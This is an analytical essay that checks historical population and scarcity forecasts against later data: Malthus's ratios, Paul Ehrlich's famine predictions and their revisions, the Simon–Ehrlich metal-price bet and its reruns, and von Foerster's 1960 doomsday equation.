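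England and Wales grew from 8.9 million people in 1801 to 17.9 million in 1851, faster than the economy of earlier centuries could have supported. Crafts and Mills attribute the growth to earlier and more common marriage, which raised births, and to better control of epidemics, above all vaccination against smallpox, which lowered deaths. They calculated that if the economy had kept its pre-1760 capacity to absorb people, real earnings would have fallen by 1840 to 12 percent of their 1780 level. They don't regard this as realistic, since people would have changed their behaviour long before then, but it shows how much population growth threatened earnings.

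Real wages rose instead, although historians argue about how much. Between 1780 and 1840 they rose by 46.5 percent on Clark's figures but by only 12 percent on Charles Feinstein's. Most of the difference comes from how the two men measured the cost of living, and Feinstein's figure is more widely accepted. After also allowing for unemployment, family size and the costs of town life, Feinstein found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. The average person probably ate a little less for part of this period, and average height fell.

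Population growth seems to have held wages down. Economists call the long delay in wage growth "Engels' pause", after Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, who blamed employers for keeping the gains of industry. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute it mainly to rapid growth in the number of workers. Crafts and Mills estimate that without this growth, real earnings in 1840 would have been 93 percent higher. Differences between counties fit this explanation. Between 1770 and 1840 Lancashire's population rose by about 370 percent, yet real wages there rose by 23 percent because industry was growing even faster. In rural Dorset the population rose by 80 percent and real wages fell by 25 percent.

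Malthus described England's past fairly well, but the old pattern was ending as he wrote. Productivity had probably been growing for two centuries, but so slowly that population growth absorbed much of the gain, and day wages showed no upward trend. In 1800, after a jump in grain prices, real earnings were 18 percent lower than in 1780. Anyone extrapolating from the wage record then would have predicted stagnation and been wrong within two generations.

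The last row of Malthus's world table, which falls in 2023, has 512 times as many people and ten times as much food as in 1798. By 2023 the population had grown from roughly 1 billion to 8.1 billion. Nobody measured the world's harvests in 1798, so the growth in food has to be estimated. By 1961 there were about three times as many people as in 1798, and if they ate no better than their ancestors, food output had tripled. World cereal production, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has tracked since then, rose about three and a half times, from about 0.9 billion tonnes in 1961 to about 3.1 billion in 2023. Together, these increases suggest that food output grew roughly elevenfold.

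| | Malthus's table for 225 years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 512 if unchecked | about 8 |
| Food | 10 at best | about 11 |

Malthus's population ratio implied 512-fold growth, 64 times the actual increase. He never expected growth that large, but he did expect population to keep pressing on the food supply, and it grew more slowly than food. His food ratio came close to actual output by accident. In 1961 output was about 3 times its starting level, far below the 7.5 times he allowed, but it then grew about three times as fast as he had thought possible and passed his ceiling. In the nineteenth century high death rates still held back population growth in much of the world, as he expected, but death rates then fell. His argument requires food to become scarcer before population growth slows, yet since the 1960s growth has slowed while cereal output per person has risen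 by about a third.

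## Ehrlich's printed forecasts compared with events

Ehrlich, unlike Malthus, gave dates, so anyone can check his forecasts, but it is harder to decide what he forecast. He published *The Population Bomb* in 1968 and changed some of the wording in a 1971 revision. He also wrote fiction about the future, gave speeches and interviews, and quoted other people's predictions with approval. His critics have often grouped all of these together as his forecasts.

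### What Ehrlich committed himself to

In the 1968 prologue, Ehrlich predicted without qualification that famines in the 1970s would kill hundreds of millions of people, and that nothing could now prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". Forty pages later he was less sure. He wrote that the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two more decades if the optimists were correct, and that massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and advised planning on that assumption.

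Ehrlich described famine as certain in the prologue and as the likelier of two outcomes in the later passage. Neither passage allowed for the fall in undernourishment that followed. The UN estimates that about a third of people in developing countries were undernourished around 1970 and about 16 percent in 2010, which is much better than Ehrlich's optimistic case.

The 1971 edition moved the prologue's deadline to the end of the 1980s and pushed back other dates, though the 1968 forecasts still count in judging Ehrlich's record. In 1968 Ehrlich wrote that the current toll of starvation was a handful compared with the numbers who would starve "in a decade or so", which he changed in 1971 to "before the end of the century". Both editions say "the next nine years will probably tell the story", which meant 1977 in the first and 1980 in the second. He also dropped a passage of gloomy expert opinion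 on India and conceded that the new wheat and rice varieties had raised hopes, though at the very best they could buy "only a decade or two" in which to stop population growth.

Ehrlich's favorite book on this subject was *Famine 1975!*, published in 1967 by William Paddock, a plant pathologist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat. The Paddocks expected famines by 1975 that American food could not relieve, and proposed to ration food aid by triage, the method army doctors use when they cannot treat everyone. They thought some countries, such as Libya with its oil money, would survive without help. Others, probably including West Pakistan, could become self-sufficient if food aid gave them time. They thought the rest, probably including India, were beyond saving and should get nothing.

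Ehrlich wrote that there was "no rational choice except to adopt some form" of the Paddocks' plan, and that their book *Famine 1975!* might be remembered as one of the most important of the age. He went further than the Paddocks by suggesting that aid might go to parts of countries, for example to West Pakistan but not East Pakistan.

### Ten claims and their outcomes

| Made | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
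|---|---|---|---|
| 1967, the Paddocks | By 1975, famines too large for American food aid to relieve | A food crisis in 1972–75, then recovery | Wrong about the scale |
| 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | A few million famine deaths | Wrong |
| 1968 | A substantial increase in the world death rate | It fell from about 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90 | Wrong |
| 1968, quoting Raymond Ewell | India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | About 175 million more people, with as much home-grown grain each as before | Wrong |
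| 1968 | The United States will need 600 billion gallons of water a day in 1984 | It used about 400 billion | Wrong |
| 1968 | Lake Michigan will soon die, as Lake Erie has | Both lakes support fishing today | Wrong |
| 1969 or 1971 | Even odds that England will not exist in 2000 | It did | Wrong |
| 1968 | World population is doubling about every 37 years | From 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in about 2011, or 43 years | Nearly right |
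| 1968 | DDT threatens the breeding of meat-eating birds | Biologists confirmed it, and the United States banned most uses in 1972 | Right |
| 1968 | Carbon dioxide is building up, and a few degrees either way would be very serious | The gas is now about 50 percent above its pre-industrial level, and the world is more than 1°C warmer | Right about the danger; no forecast of the direction |

The death rate is the clearest of these tests because it doesn't require deciding which deaths were due to hunger. At the lowest reading, "hundreds of millions" means 200 million deaths in ten years, or 20 million a year. In a world of about 4 billion people, that is 5 extra deaths per thousand each year, which would have raised the death rate from 13 to about 18. The half-billion deaths in Ehrlich's most optimistic scenario would have nearly doubled it. Increases that large would show up even in patchy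 statistics.

The water claim shows how Ehrlich arrived at some of his numbers. Americans were using about 360 billion gallons a day, by his figures, and use had been rising quickly, so he put the 1984 requirement at 600 billion. He stated that figure unconditionally, and added that if current trends continued the country would be "quite literally" dying of thirst that year. Use levelled off around 1980 and then declined slightly, although the population kept growing.

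Ehrlich also expected the American birth rate to rise as the children of the baby boom started families. It rose for two years, then fell from about 18 per thousand in 1970 to under 15 in 1975. He was right about the number of women reaching childbearing age, but he assumed they would want as many children as their mothers did.

Ehrlich made the same mistake with Costa Rica. Half its people were under 15, and its population was doubling every 17 years. He calculated that if the trend continued, the country would have twice as many people to feed in 1983 as in 1966, and he asked how its doctors would keep the death rate down without enough food. By 1983 the population had grown by only about 60 percent because Costa Ricans were having far fewer children, and the death rate had fallen by roughly half.

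### India

Critics often attribute to Ehrlich a statement by Raymond Ewell, who did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. Ehrlich introduced Ewell as one of two experts on the Indian food situation and quoted him at length. He denied that Ewell was a lone pessimist, saying he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". Because Ehrlich endorsed Ewell's forecast, it is fair to count it against him.

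Ewell's claim was narrower than the version in circulation. He thought India could feed the extra people by 2000, and perhaps by 1990, but that 13 years was too short because new techniques take time to learn. Indian harvests grew faster than he expected. According to India's official figures, the grain harvest rose 36 percent, from 95 million tonnes in 1967–68 to 130 million in 1980–81, while the population grew by about a third. The 1967–68 harvest was a good one, so starting from that year does not exaggerate the increase. Over the same period, India stopped depending on American wheat shipments.

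The other expert, Louis Bean, made a more careful forecast at the Second International Conference on the War on Hunger. He had studied 18 years of Indian grain production and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two to three years. Production was 94 million tonnes in 1968–69, inside his range, but rose to 99.5 million and 108 million in the next two years. Because Bean gave a date, a range and odds, readers can easily see that his forecast held for one year and then failed.

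Ehrlich's doubt that India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971 was closer to right than his critics allow. India still imported about 2 million tonnes of grain that year and bought much more in the mid-1970s after poor harvests. But it was close to self-sufficient by the end of the decade, so he was wrong to add "if ever". He also overstated India's population growth, which he put at 14 to 18 million people a year, or close to 3 percent. The censuses of 1961 and 1971 show an average of about 11 million a year, or 2.2 percent.

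Under the Paddocks' plan, the United States would have stopped sending food to India, which went on to feed itself within about twelve years. Ending the shipments would have hurt the Indians who were living on American wheat in 1967, although Ehrlich had argued that acting on his book would leave people better off even if he was wrong.

Bangladesh, the former East Pakistan, came closest to a trial of the triage policy. Floods in 1974 destroyed crops and put rural labourers out of work, and rice prices soared. The United States held up food aid that year because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba, rather than as triage. Earlier shipments might have saved some of the people who died in the famine that followed.

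### Famine deaths since 1960

At the end of 1974, a reader could reasonably have thought that the disaster Ehrlich forecast was beginning. Harvests had failed in several countries in 1972, the Soviet Union had bought huge quantities of American grain, and world prices had risen steeply. Famine had struck Ethiopia, Bangladesh and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

The death toll was still far below the forecast. Estimates of deaths in Bangladesh run from the official figure of about 26,000 to 1.5 million. Estimates reach 200,000 for Ethiopia in the early 1970s and are around 100,000 for the Sahel. In Cambodia, between 1.5 and 2 million people died of starvation, disease or execution under the Khmer Rouge. The highest figures, including executions, add up to less than 4 million deaths, about one-fiftieth of the lowest reading of Ehrlich's forecast.

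The worst famine of the twentieth century happened before Ehrlich wrote. It killed between 15 and 45 million people in China from 1959 to 1961, during and after the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to collectivize and industrialize the country at the same time. The outside world did not learn how many had died until the 1980s. Later in the 1960s, war and blockade starved between half a million and 3 million people in Biafra, the region that tried to leave Nigeria in 1967.

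Later famines killed fewer people, even though the world's population kept growing. The Ethiopian famine of 1983–85 killed between 400,000 and a million. Estimates for North Korea in the 1990s range from a few hundred thousand to more than 2 million. About 260,000 people died in Somalia around 2011. In nearly all these cases a government or an army took food away, blocked it or refused to admit that people were hungry. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person during its 1974 famine than in the years just before and after. The people who starved had lost the wages they needed to buy food.

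The two most prominent famines of the 2020s fit this pattern. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a UN-backed body, declares famine in an area when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day. That death rate equals 73 per thousand people a year, nearly ten times the world's normal rate.

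In the famines in Sudan and Gaza, food existed outside the fighting but did not reach the people who needed it. In August 2024 the body's reviewers found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan, and later in other parts of the country. The Sudanese army had been at war with a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023, and besieging troops had cut towns off from food. In August 2025 the reviewers found famine in and around Gaza City after nearly two years of war and heavy Israeli restrictions on supplies. Israel rejected the finding. In December, after a ceasefire had allowed more food in, the reviewers reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

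Ehrlich might have answered that war was one of the consequences he predicted, since he wrote that "population pressures promote wars", whether those pressures are real or imagined. But counting Sudan in his favour would require evidence that crowding started the war, which began as a power struggle between two generals.

### What held up

Ehrlich's basic population arithmetic was sound. The many children already born kept growth going for decades even as families became smaller, and the world added its next 3.5 billion people almost as quickly as his doubling time implied.

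The environmental chapters have held up better than those about food. Ehrlich explained that DDT breaks down slowly and becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain, so that hawks and eagles receive the largest doses. Bird populations recovered after governments restricted it. He reported that burning fossil fuels had raised the carbon dioxide in the air by some 15 percent in a century, which agrees with modern measurements. He thought dust and vapour trails might be offsetting the warming and said scientists could not yet predict the overall result, which accurately described what they knew in 1968. He deserves credit for the warning, though he did not forecast a specific temperature or date.

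Ehrlich made mistakes here too, usually by presenting a real problem as an imminent collapse. Lake Erie was badly polluted, but "has died" was an exaggeration, and its fish became plentiful again after the United States and Canada cut the phosphorus going into it. He also wrote that he would not be surprised if people virtually emptied the sea of fish within "a few decades or less". The marine catch instead grew by roughly half and then levelled off at around 80 million tonnes a year, though the share of fish stocks that are overfished has risen from about a tenth in the mid-1970s to more than a third.

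Ehrlich was wrong to rule out large gains from ploughing new land. He argued that people leave land unfarmed "for excellent reasons" such as bad soil. Much of the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna, had poor, acid soil of this kind. Farmers there began treating it with lime and fertilizer in the 1970s, and the Cerrado became one of the world's major soybean regions.

### Stories and remarks

Some of Ehrlich's most quoted predictions come from fiction. "Eco-Catastrophe!", which *Ramparts* published in 1969, looks back on disasters as if they had already happened, including the death of the oceans in 1979. In an extract quoted in the polemical essay *Paul Ehrlich and the madness of climate alarmists*, pests destroy the new high-yield crops until people realize that the Green Revolution "had turned brown". The catalogue entry Author Wars' *Eco-Catastrophe!* lists the piece as short fiction, reprinted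 in *Best SF: 1969*. A short story should not be scored line by line, but Ehrlich was a scientist describing a danger he believed in, and he set the story only ten years ahead.

The claim that 65 million Americans would starve comes from another imagined history, which Ehrlich wrote for *The Progressive* in 1970 and which places the deaths in the 1980s. Econlib (2015) quotes a *New York Times* article that listed the claim among his forecasts for the 1970s. The same list includes his 1970 statement, made in his own voice, that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". He defined the end as an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. That forecast had a deadline of 1985, and it was wrong.

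As he was about to board a plane after a visit to London, Ehrlich said that if he were a gambler he would "take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". The essay on climate alarmists dates the visit to 1969, while other accounts date the speech to September 1971. One outcome cannot refute a forecast of even odds, because even a good forecaster is wrong half the time at those odds. But countries the size of England very rarely disappear within thirty years, and someone using that historical rate would have given odds of hundreds to one against. Ehrlich later admitted that he would have lost the bet, and added that England had all kinds of problems, like everywhere else.

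### The Ehrlichs' defence

In their 2009 article, Paul and Anne Ehrlich blamed much of the criticism on the scenarios in the book's second chapter. They admitted that these were far off, especially in their timing, and said that readers had mistaken aids to thinking for predictions. This defence is partly fair, because the scenarios also contain a few lucky hits that nobody credits Ehrlich with foreseeing. One scenario, set in 1979, mentions wage and price controls and a devalued dollar as past events, and President Nixon introduced both in 1971.

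The caveat that the scenarios are not predictions does not apply to the prologue, which is not a scenario, or to the first chapter, which repeats that there will be famines. The timing of the forecast mattered most for policy, because the case for cutting off food aid to India depended on disaster arriving before Indian farmers could improve their yields.

Another argument is that Ehrlich's warning helped to prevent the disaster, but he wrote as though the disaster were nearly certain whatever he said. He put the chance that Americans would adopt the policies he wanted at about one in a thousand, and hoped that his readers might raise it to one in a hundred. A forecaster who expected the warning to work would have given a very different probability.

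The Ehrlichs also counted hunger deaths differently, including deaths from illnesses that malnutrition made fatal, and estimated that 200 to 300 million people had died since 1968. Even if that estimate is correct, it averages 5 to 7 million deaths a year over 41 years, well below the 10 million a year that Ehrlich gave in 1971 as a minimum for the 1970s.

In 1968 Ehrlich reported 3.5 million hunger deaths a year in a world of about 3.5 billion people, or one death per thousand. The Ehrlichs' own count for the next four decades, when the population averaged about 5 billion, implies between 1.0 and 1.4 deaths per thousand a year. By their reckoning, hunger went on killing people at about the 1968 rate or somewhat faster. That is a terrible toll, and it resembles the case that Ehrlich attributed to the optimists, in which existing misery continues.

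The Ehrlichs' boldest claim was that the book's most serious flaw was being "much too optimistic about the future". In a 2015 interview, Paul Ehrlich said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". The original text gives this view some basis, since he wrote in 1968 that environmental damage might in the long view cause more death and misery than "any conceivable food-population gap". But he gave no date for that harm, so the warning does not make up for his failed forecast of famine in the 1970s. A warming climate may yet harm food supplies badly, but that would not show that famine was unavoidable in the 1970s.

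The Canadian journalist Dan Gardner interviewed Ehrlich at length for *Future Babble* (2010) and reported that he admitted only one outright mistake, missing the destruction of the rain forests. Gardner pointed out that this error made the original warning look too mild. He also objected that Ehrlich claimed credit for predicting AIDS based on what he wrote in 1968 about a "super flu" and plague spreading among hungry, crowded people. AIDS spread by other means and hit some well-fed populations hard.

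### How people judged him in 2026

After Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, assessments of his life returned to the famine forecast. The BBC programme page *Paul Ehrlich*, published the following week, set out to explain why his predictions had failed. Its subtitle calls him the man who bet that England wouldn't exist by 2000, although he had placed no bet. It also quotes the book's opening in its revised wording, which puts the deadline in the 1980s and is kinder to him than the original. In a Bloomberg column, Moss judged the predictions both wrong and harmful. The charge of harm is more serious, and it depends on what governments did in the name of population control.

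Ehrlich's fame partly explains how harshly his forecasts have been judged. Others made similar forecasts, the Paddocks before him, but Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times, by The Conversation's count. His wager with the economist Julian Simon over metal prices, which he lost in 1990, also kept his record in the news.

### Who did better in the 1960s

In his own book, Ehrlich quoted one of the better forecasters, Lester Brown, who ran the International Agricultural Development Service, a US government agency. Brown reported that farmers had planted about 16 million acres with new grain varieties in the 1967–68 season. He thought the area might double the next year, and it roughly did. He expected West Pakistan's wheat crop to beat the previous record by some 10 percent, but the margin was about 40 percent. He also listed what could go wrong, including a shortage of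 credit for small farmers, falling prices, poor markets and land unsuited to the new seeds.

Madan Kaul, a minister at the Indian embassy, hoped that India would feed itself by 1971. Ehrlich called this a fantasy. India did come to feed itself, but several years later than Kaul had hoped.

Like Brown, Ehrlich knew about the new varieties. He wrote that the programme to introduce them had the "highest potential" for reducing the coming famines, and that they could at least double yields in good conditions. He discounted them because nobody had tested them for long in ordinary fields, and because William Paddock had warned that an unknown disease might sweep through a crop planted so quickly. These worries were sensible, but he was wrong to assume that the varieties would fail soon enough for famine to follow, when the evidence left a wide range of outcomes possible.

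Ehrlich also mistook short-term changes for lasting trends, an error he mocked in others. He compared optimists who took a small fall in the birth rate for the end of the population explosion to someone who feels two degrees of warming on 22 December and expects spring. He treated the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966 as the start of a lasting crisis, and attributed the 1967 recovery mostly to good weather. Brown looked at how many acres farmers had sown, which was a better guide to the next few harvests than the last two harvests were.

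Brown was less successful in *Who Will Feed China?* (1995), which argued that by 2030 China would need to import more grain than the whole world exported at the time. By the early 2020s China was importing large amounts of soybeans and some maize, but it still grew nearly all its own rice and wheat.

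## Bets on the price of raw materials

The economist Julian Simon thought that Ehrlich should face consequences for being wrong. In 1980, in the journal *Social Science Quarterly*, he offered to take Ehrlich's even-money bet that England would not exist in 2000. More realistically, he also offered to stake $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run, and let Ehrlich choose the materials and the date. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Holdren and John Harte replied that they would accept "before other greedy people jump in", as quoted by the free-market blog MasterResource.

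### Price as a measure of scarcity

Simon (1993) argued in *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, a draft chapter for a new edition of his 1981 book, that the best measure of a material's scarcity is its price compared with something else, such as wages or prices in general. If copper were much scarcer than it is, he reasoned, traders who expected a shortage would buy it early and hold it for sale later, so people would still find copper for sale, but at a higher price. He allowed for exceptions. A government can hold a price down, and a cartel can push one up, as the oil exporters' group OPEC did in 1973, when oil cost no more to produce than before.

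A common way to forecast scarcity is to estimate how much metal is in known deposits and subtract what people will use. If mines hold 300 million tonnes and the world uses 10 million a year, the metal would run out in thirty years. Simon objected that known deposits grow as people use more, because companies look for ore when they expect to need it. In 1976 the scientist Earl Cook forecast growing scarcity of mercury because the stock was finite and the price had recently risen. The price began falling again almost at once.

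Simon explained such episodes with a theory from the conclusion to *The Ultimate Resource*. More people with higher incomes want more of a material, so its price rises. The higher price makes it worthwhile to look for new deposits and substitutes, and though many searchers fail, some succeed. Most economists would agree with this much, but Simon also claimed that the price ends up lower than before the shortage, because the new knowledge outlasts it. The theory doesn't guarantee this, since miners also use up the richest ores first.

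Simon's rule was to project a trend forward if he could explain it or the data were overwhelming, and if there was no convincing reason to expect the future to differ from the past. He compared this to judging a racehorse by its past races rather than by a vet's inspection of its bones. The rule is close to Condorcet's method. It leaves plenty of room for dispute about what counts as a convincing reason, and Ehrlich thought the fastest population growth in history was one.

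### The bet and its result

Simon had reduced the stake to $1,000, and Ehrlich's side bought, on paper, $200 worth of each of five metals at the prices of 29 September 1980: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ten years later, Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

Simon's possible loss had no limit, but Ehrlich's side could lose at most the inflation-adjusted value of the basket, because a price can't fall below zero. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) analyses the bet as a short sale, in which someone sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price.

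By 1990 the world had over 800 million more people, and all five metals were cheaper in real terms. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) uses average prices for each year and reports that real prices fell by more than 60 percent for tin and tungsten, about 20 percent for copper, and only slightly for nickel and chromium. The prices usually quoted for the bet show a larger fall for chromium, from $3.90 a pound to $3.70, or 40 percent after inflation, while tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88, or 72 percent after inflation.

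In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. The real price of the basket had fallen by 36 percent, according to *Luck or Insight?*, a Human Progress article by two admirers of Simon. The check suggests a larger fall, 57.6 percent, because it was in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent, so a basket that kept up with inflation would have cost about $1,580. It cost about $1,004, and the $576 gap is 36 percent of $1,580.

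Some of the fall in prices fits Simon's theory. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the drop in copper's price to a new extraction method. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows listed substitutes that people suggested at the time, including fiber optics for copper wire, aluminum and plastic for tin packaging, and ceramics for tungsten steel.

Tin's price also fell for a political reason. International agreements had kept it high until 1985, as Wellmer and Kürsten (1992) show, and the high price encouraged new mines in Brazil and made packagers switch to other materials. Then the International Tin Council, which had been buying the surplus, ran out of money, and the price fell by more than half within months. Ehrlich had therefore bought tin at an inflated price. Simon's original offer covered only materials that governments did not control,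 so tin arguably should not have been in the basket. But tin accounts for only about two-fifths of Ehrlich's loss, and Simon would have won without it.

### Was Simon lucky?

Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* notes that Simon always admitted he could lose. Several researchers have since rerun the bet over other periods to see how often he would have lost.

| Rerun | Periods | Metal prices compared with | Simon wins | Ehrlich wins |
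|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 of ten years, 1900–2008 | consumer prices | 38.4% | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 of 25 years, 1900–2008 | consumer prices | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| Human Progress | 110 of ten years, 1900–2019 | wages | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Human Progress | 73 of ten years, without war years | wages | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Our World in Data | each decade since 1900, each metal separately | consumer prices | about half | about half |

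*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010), the best-known rerun of the bet, favors Ehrlich, but its 99 ten-year periods overlap, so they are not 99 separate tests. The period from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the one that starts in 1951, and the record contains only about eleven decades that do not overlap. Ehrlich's share of wins is equivalent to roughly seven in eleven, and a fair coin would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. Kiel and colleagues also calculate that Ehrlich would have gained 12.8 percent on the average bet, but he could gain on average even if prices did not rise overall. If a price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, it ends where it began, yet with $1,000 bet each decade, Ehrlich wins $1,000 on the first bet and loses only $500 on the second.

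The outcome of such a bet depends heavily on its starting year. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) reproduces a calculation in which Simon wins eight of the ten bets that start in the 1980s but only four of the ten that start in the 1990s. The actual bet began after years of steep price rises and covered one of the 15 worst decades for Ehrlich, whose best decade began in 1998. Someone who knew only the record since 1900 would have given Simon slightly worse than even odds in 1980, so his win is weak evidence for his theory.

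Human Progress gets a different answer because it compares metal prices with the pay of American blue-collar workers, whose hourly earnings rose about 236-fold between 1900 and 2019. The price of the basket rose only 30-fold, so an hour's work bought nearly eight times as much metal. But consumer prices also rose about 30-fold, so the real price of the metals hardly changed and the gain came from higher pay. By this measure, a metal whose real price had doubled would still count as almost four times more abundant. Simon thought wages were the most important comparison, and they do show what workers can afford, but they are a poor guide to whether metal is getting harder to obtain. Leaving out war years helps Simon's case further, partly because it removes much of the price boom of the 2000s.

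### Prices over the long run

Simon believed that the real prices of most raw materials had been falling since at least 1800. In *From boom to bust*, Jacks (2024) finds an overall rise since 1900. He tracks 42 commodities, including food, energy and metals, weighted by the value of their production in 1975. By 2023 their real price was 41 percent higher than in 1900, 47 percent higher than in 1950 and 16 percent higher than in 1975. A boom at the end of the series does not explain the rise, because the latest long cycle began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was near its low point in 2023.

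An increase of 41 percent over 123 years is only 0.28 percent a year, far less than the steep rise that Ehrlich expected. The five metals in the bet cost about as much in real terms as they did in 1900, according to Our World in Data, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. This strongly supports the ordinary part of Simon's theory, that supply responds to demand, but it counts against his bolder claim that shortages leave prices lower than before.

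Simon lost a later bet on timber. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor, $1,000 that its real price would fall over five years, and he paid up in 1997 because he expected to lose. In 2000 an economist, Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi, bet South that the real price of oil would fall from about $30 a barrel to $25 by 2010. Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?* recounts a 2005 bet in which the investment banker Matthew Simmons staked $5,000 against the journalist John Tierney that oil would cost $200 in 2010. Oil averaged about $80 that year, so Madjd-Sadjadi, the optimist, and Simmons, the pessimist, both lost. Even after inflation, the price was more than double Madjd-Sadjadi's forecast and less than half of Simmons's.

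### What metal prices leave out

Ten years is too short to test claims about the long run. Recessions, cartels, wars and speculation all move metal prices, as Kiel and colleagues point out, and any of them can hide a slow change in scarcity. A longer bet would reduce that problem but not the other problems.

Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how scarce resources are overall. If copper and tin become harder to mine at the same rate, neither becomes more expensive relative to the other. This objection has less force here because the bet compared metals with consumer goods and services in general, many of which, such as haircuts, use very little metal. Another objection, in Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus’s Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong*, is that prices reflect what investors believe about scarcity. Simon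 considered this a strength, since traders lose money when they are wrong. But traders in 1980 could not know what engineers would invent by 2030, or how much ore was left to find.

Metals are also a small part of the economy. Simon calculated that minerals and energy made up 1.6 percent of American national product in 1988, and he called the cost of minerals "almost irrelevant to our standard of living". If that is right, Ehrlich could have won the bet without anyone becoming noticeably poorer. His main forecast was about famine, which a bet on metal prices could not test.

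The bet's most serious omission is everything that has no price. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a tribute by a friend of Ehrlich's, argues that nature's most important contributions to human welfare, such as a stable climate, clean air and the variety of species, are public goods that nobody buys or sells. This limits Simon's theory as well as the bet, because the process he described starts with a rise in price. A copper shortage raises the price of copper and miners respond, but a buildup of carbon dioxide in the air raises no price unless a government imposes one.

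Ehrlich told the same friend that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to understand how strongly markets push commodity prices down. In public, however, he said that he had been "schnookered" and that metal prices have little to do with environmental quality.

### The offer of 1995

Simon wanted a rematch. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. Their list included:

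- a warmer climate, with more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air
- more ozone near the ground and more sulfur dioxide from Asia
- less cropland, soil, rice and wheat, firewood and ocean fish per person
- less virgin tropical forest and fewer species
- more AIDS deaths, lower sperm counts and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity

Simon refused. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy or food supply. He also thought that bad government policy caused many environmental problems, and that pollution tends to fall once people become rich enough to care about it. In *Resources and Population* (1996) he repeated his own offer to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material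 human welfare would improve. His opponent could pick the trend, the country and the year.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) calculated in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. That would have put them $10,000 ahead of Simon. With data past 2004, the score changes to nine against three. For example, AIDS deaths rose as forecast and then fell steeply.

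Simon would have done much better on the measures he preferred. Between 1994 and 2004 life expectancy rose by 2.6 years, to 68.7, and by 2018 it was 72.6. Food supply per person increased, and so did fish consumption if farmed fish are included. He would have lost only on skin cancer, which became slightly more common.

A bet can separate two theories only if they predict different results, and several of the 15 trends fail that test. Farmland per person falls almost automatically when population grows, and Simon expected it to fall because farmers were getting more from each acre. *Truth Serum*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, makes a similar point about firewood, which people stop burning as they get richer. Warming, deforestation and the loss of species are different, because they can do lasting harm. Simon's preferred measures, such as life expectancy, could keep improving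 throughout a ten-year bet while the climate risk grew, because much of the damage from carbon dioxide comes decades after people emit it.

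## Population curves and computer models compared with later data

An equation or a computer model gives a figure for every year, so later data can show when it began to go wrong, and sometimes why, whereas a bet checks a forecast on a single date. Forecasters have fitted curves to total population, simulated the whole world economy, and followed each generation from birth to death. These methods have varied widely in accuracy.

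### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in the journal *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. On that date, they wrote, the human population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, checked them for figures that merely repeated one another, and fitted this curve:

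*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is almost 1, so the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. That is about 3 billion people with 60 years left, 6 billion with 30, and 12 billion with 15.

This is hyperbolic growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that a larger human population might grow faster, because people can communicate and work together against nature. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, which gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster's group instead let the growth rate rise almost in proportion to the population. If it rises exactly in proportion, then d*N*/d*t* = *aN*², and 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *a*, every year until it reaches zero, when the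 population is infinite. Kremer's 1993 model leads to much the same equation.

The S-shaped curve also had a poor record. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted one to US census data and predicted that the population would level off at 197 million. It passed that number in the 1960s.

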